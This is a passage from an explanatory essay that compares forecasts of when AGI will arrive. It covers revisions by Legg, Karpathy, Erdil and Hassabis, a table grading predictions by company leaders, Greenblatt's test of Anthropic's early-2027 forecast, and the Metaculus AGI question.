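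This looks like 15 years of consistency, but it hides a large change. A log-normal curve that starts at the beginning of 2012, with the peak and mean he gave, has its median near the end of 2026 and puts about 57% of the probability before 2028. Legg does not think AGI has arrived yet. The half of the curve that lies in the past should therefore drop out, which leaves this chance of arrival before 2028:

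(0.574 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) ≈ 15%

Legg's 2011 forecast, updated only for AGI not having arrived by late November 2026, would give a probability of 15%. He now says 65%, so other evidence since 2011 must have raised his estimate substantially.

Legg's definition of the target may also have changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI also covers exceptional feats, such as new scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years later. If "human-level" in 2011 meant something closer to full AGI, his date has moved into the 2030s. He proposes a demanding test, in which an AI counts only if teams with full access to the system cannot find a weak point after months of searching.

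### People with long timelines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI, which he defined as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. His reasons included that agents did not learn continually and were poor at using computers, and he thought researchers would solve these problems one at a time. A few months later he wrote that coding agents had basically begun to work in December 2025. That weakens one of his reasons, though coding is the easiest case for AI and his estimate of a decade was an average over many problems.

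In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that AI able to replace a remote worker would arrive around 2045 or later. They argued that AI still lacked many abilities, that each would take much more compute and data to acquire, and that compute could not keep growing at its recent pace after about 2030 without outgrowing the economy. They also doubted that AI research alone could set off an explosion, since most economic growth comes from many industries improving together. The two were leaving Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they had a commercial reason to predict earlier dates.

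Erdil has since moved closer to the majority. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's November median for full automation as 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo, debating him, put the chance above 50%. If the two milestones are treated as one, Erdil's figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year after that. His disagreement with Kokotajlo over the next two years is therefore much smaller than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. For 2027, Erdil also predicts that AI will beat any game on the Steam store and that robots will do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

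Patel has changed his forecast more than Erdil has. In 2025 he argued that models were less useful than they looked because they could not learn on the job, and he gave even odds that AI would learn as people do by 2032. In November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that being unable to learn on the job makes models less productive, but he changed his forecast because of AI doing AI research.

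### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders have made some of the boldest dated predictions, and several have come due:

| Leader | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed, but later true of leading AI companies |
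| Sam Altman | June 2025 | Systems that find new insights, likely in 2026 | Came true |

AI Forecast Ledger grades the first three predictions and Hinton's as missed. Of the 11 predictions on its list in September 2026, five had come due and one had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that prediction, giving it at least 16% in a public disagreement with Christiano, who gave it 8%.

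One in five is a poor record, but the sample is tiny and the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions. Predictions of early arrival also come due first, so a list like this one initially overrepresents overconfident forecasters. This is the opposite of the bias in Todd's review.

In May 2022, Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

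Altman's forecasts are harder to prove wrong. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI was poorly defined, and that he wished people could agree it had "whooshed by" so that they could talk about superintelligence. In October 2025 he did set OpenAI the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, and neither goal came with a test that an outsider could apply.

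In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. In May 2026 he put it around 2030, and in October he said it was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. He attributed the shorter estimate partly to autonomous agents and said he was "updating nearer and nearer".

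Gary Marcus noticed that Demis Hassabis's standard for AGI may have changed along with his forecast. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis at Davos in January, where he said that AGI was five to ten years away and would need physical skill and all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to invent general relativity or a new style of painting. In May he gave "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus prefers the January version and thinks AGI will not come this decade. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has also said that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so listeners cannot treat everything he says as his best estimate.

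### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

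Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025. He reasoned that the AI Anthropic predicted could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly cannot do any of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed. Anthropic had not given a probability, so he assumed about 50%.

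He also wanted a test before 2027. Working backwards from March 2027, he took the events of *AI 2027* and squeezed them into 60% of the time:

| By | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
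| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Progress has been ahead of this schedule on one measure and far behind on the other. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as productive, and by October some said twelve. But the September row also assumed that AI would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of a few weeks, and Naam reports that at OpenAI it reached 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The schedule was for Anthropic, whose figures may be better, but the gap is enormous. Self-reported speed is the less reliable measure, as METR's studies of programmers have shown. With a few weeks left, the December row looks out of reach.

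Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that METR's trend pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, far short of what Anthropic's forecast required. METR's measurements passed 16 hours by May. That undermines his reason, though his conclusion may still be right. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, which makes 6% look low for July, but Anthropic's "early 2027" forecast still looks ambitious.

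### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to distrust the leaders of AI companies. Promising AGI soon helps them raise capital and recruit staff, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start such companies. But 80,000 Hours would not ignore the leaders, because they see unreleased models and, though too optimistic, have been closer to the truth about recent progress than most other groups.

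The November METR report supports that view. Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims that their research was speeding up had sounded like marketing to many outsiders, but METR found an acceleration at Anthropic of roughly the size the company had suggested. According to Cotra, Anthropic also wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company can be sued over misleading statements in such a filing, so it has more reason to be accurate there than on a podcast, but Anthropic is also trying to sell shares to potential investors who read it.

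Financial interests can also distort claims by AI safety organisations. Infobae cites a remark by the news site Gizmodo that some of these organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Leaders of AI companies have inside knowledge of what their current models can do and how fast the next ones are improving, but little special knowledge of when AI will transform offices and factories. Their worst forecasts, such as Altman's on agents and Musk's on superhuman AI, either concerned these wider effects or were not based on measurements.

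### The Metaculus question

Metaculus lets thousands of people forecast the same question, so nobody can switch definitions between one forecast and the next. Its best-known AI question opened in 2020 and asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people may send it text, images and audio.
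- It can direct a robot to assemble a scale model car, the 1:8 Ferrari 312 T4, from human-readable instructions.
- It averages 90% on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on its first attempt.

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away. The latest available figures, from February 2026 and reported by 80,000 Hours, are a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they were a year earlier.

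Half of that delay could simply reflect a year passing without AGI. The median went from about six years away to about seven, so the community had become only slightly more pessimistic.

80,000 Hours calls the conditions too strict because they require a robot that can assemble a model car, which an AI wouldn't need for most remote jobs or scientific research. They are also too loose, because they don't require working independently for weeks or having an original idea, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. AI has probably met the exam condition already. The Turing test condition is harder to judge because published tests have been much shorter than the required two hours, but most of the remaining wait is probably for the model car. A forecaster who takes the conditions literally should therefore change their forecast less in response to METR's report on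 AI research than Lifland or Cotra did.

Comparing forecasts that share a definition also shows how much they depend on who is asked. In 2022, thirty-three superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048 under the same conditions. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. The 2022 group answered before ChatGPT came out, which explains some of the 18-year difference. The Metaculus median can also shift as users join and leave.
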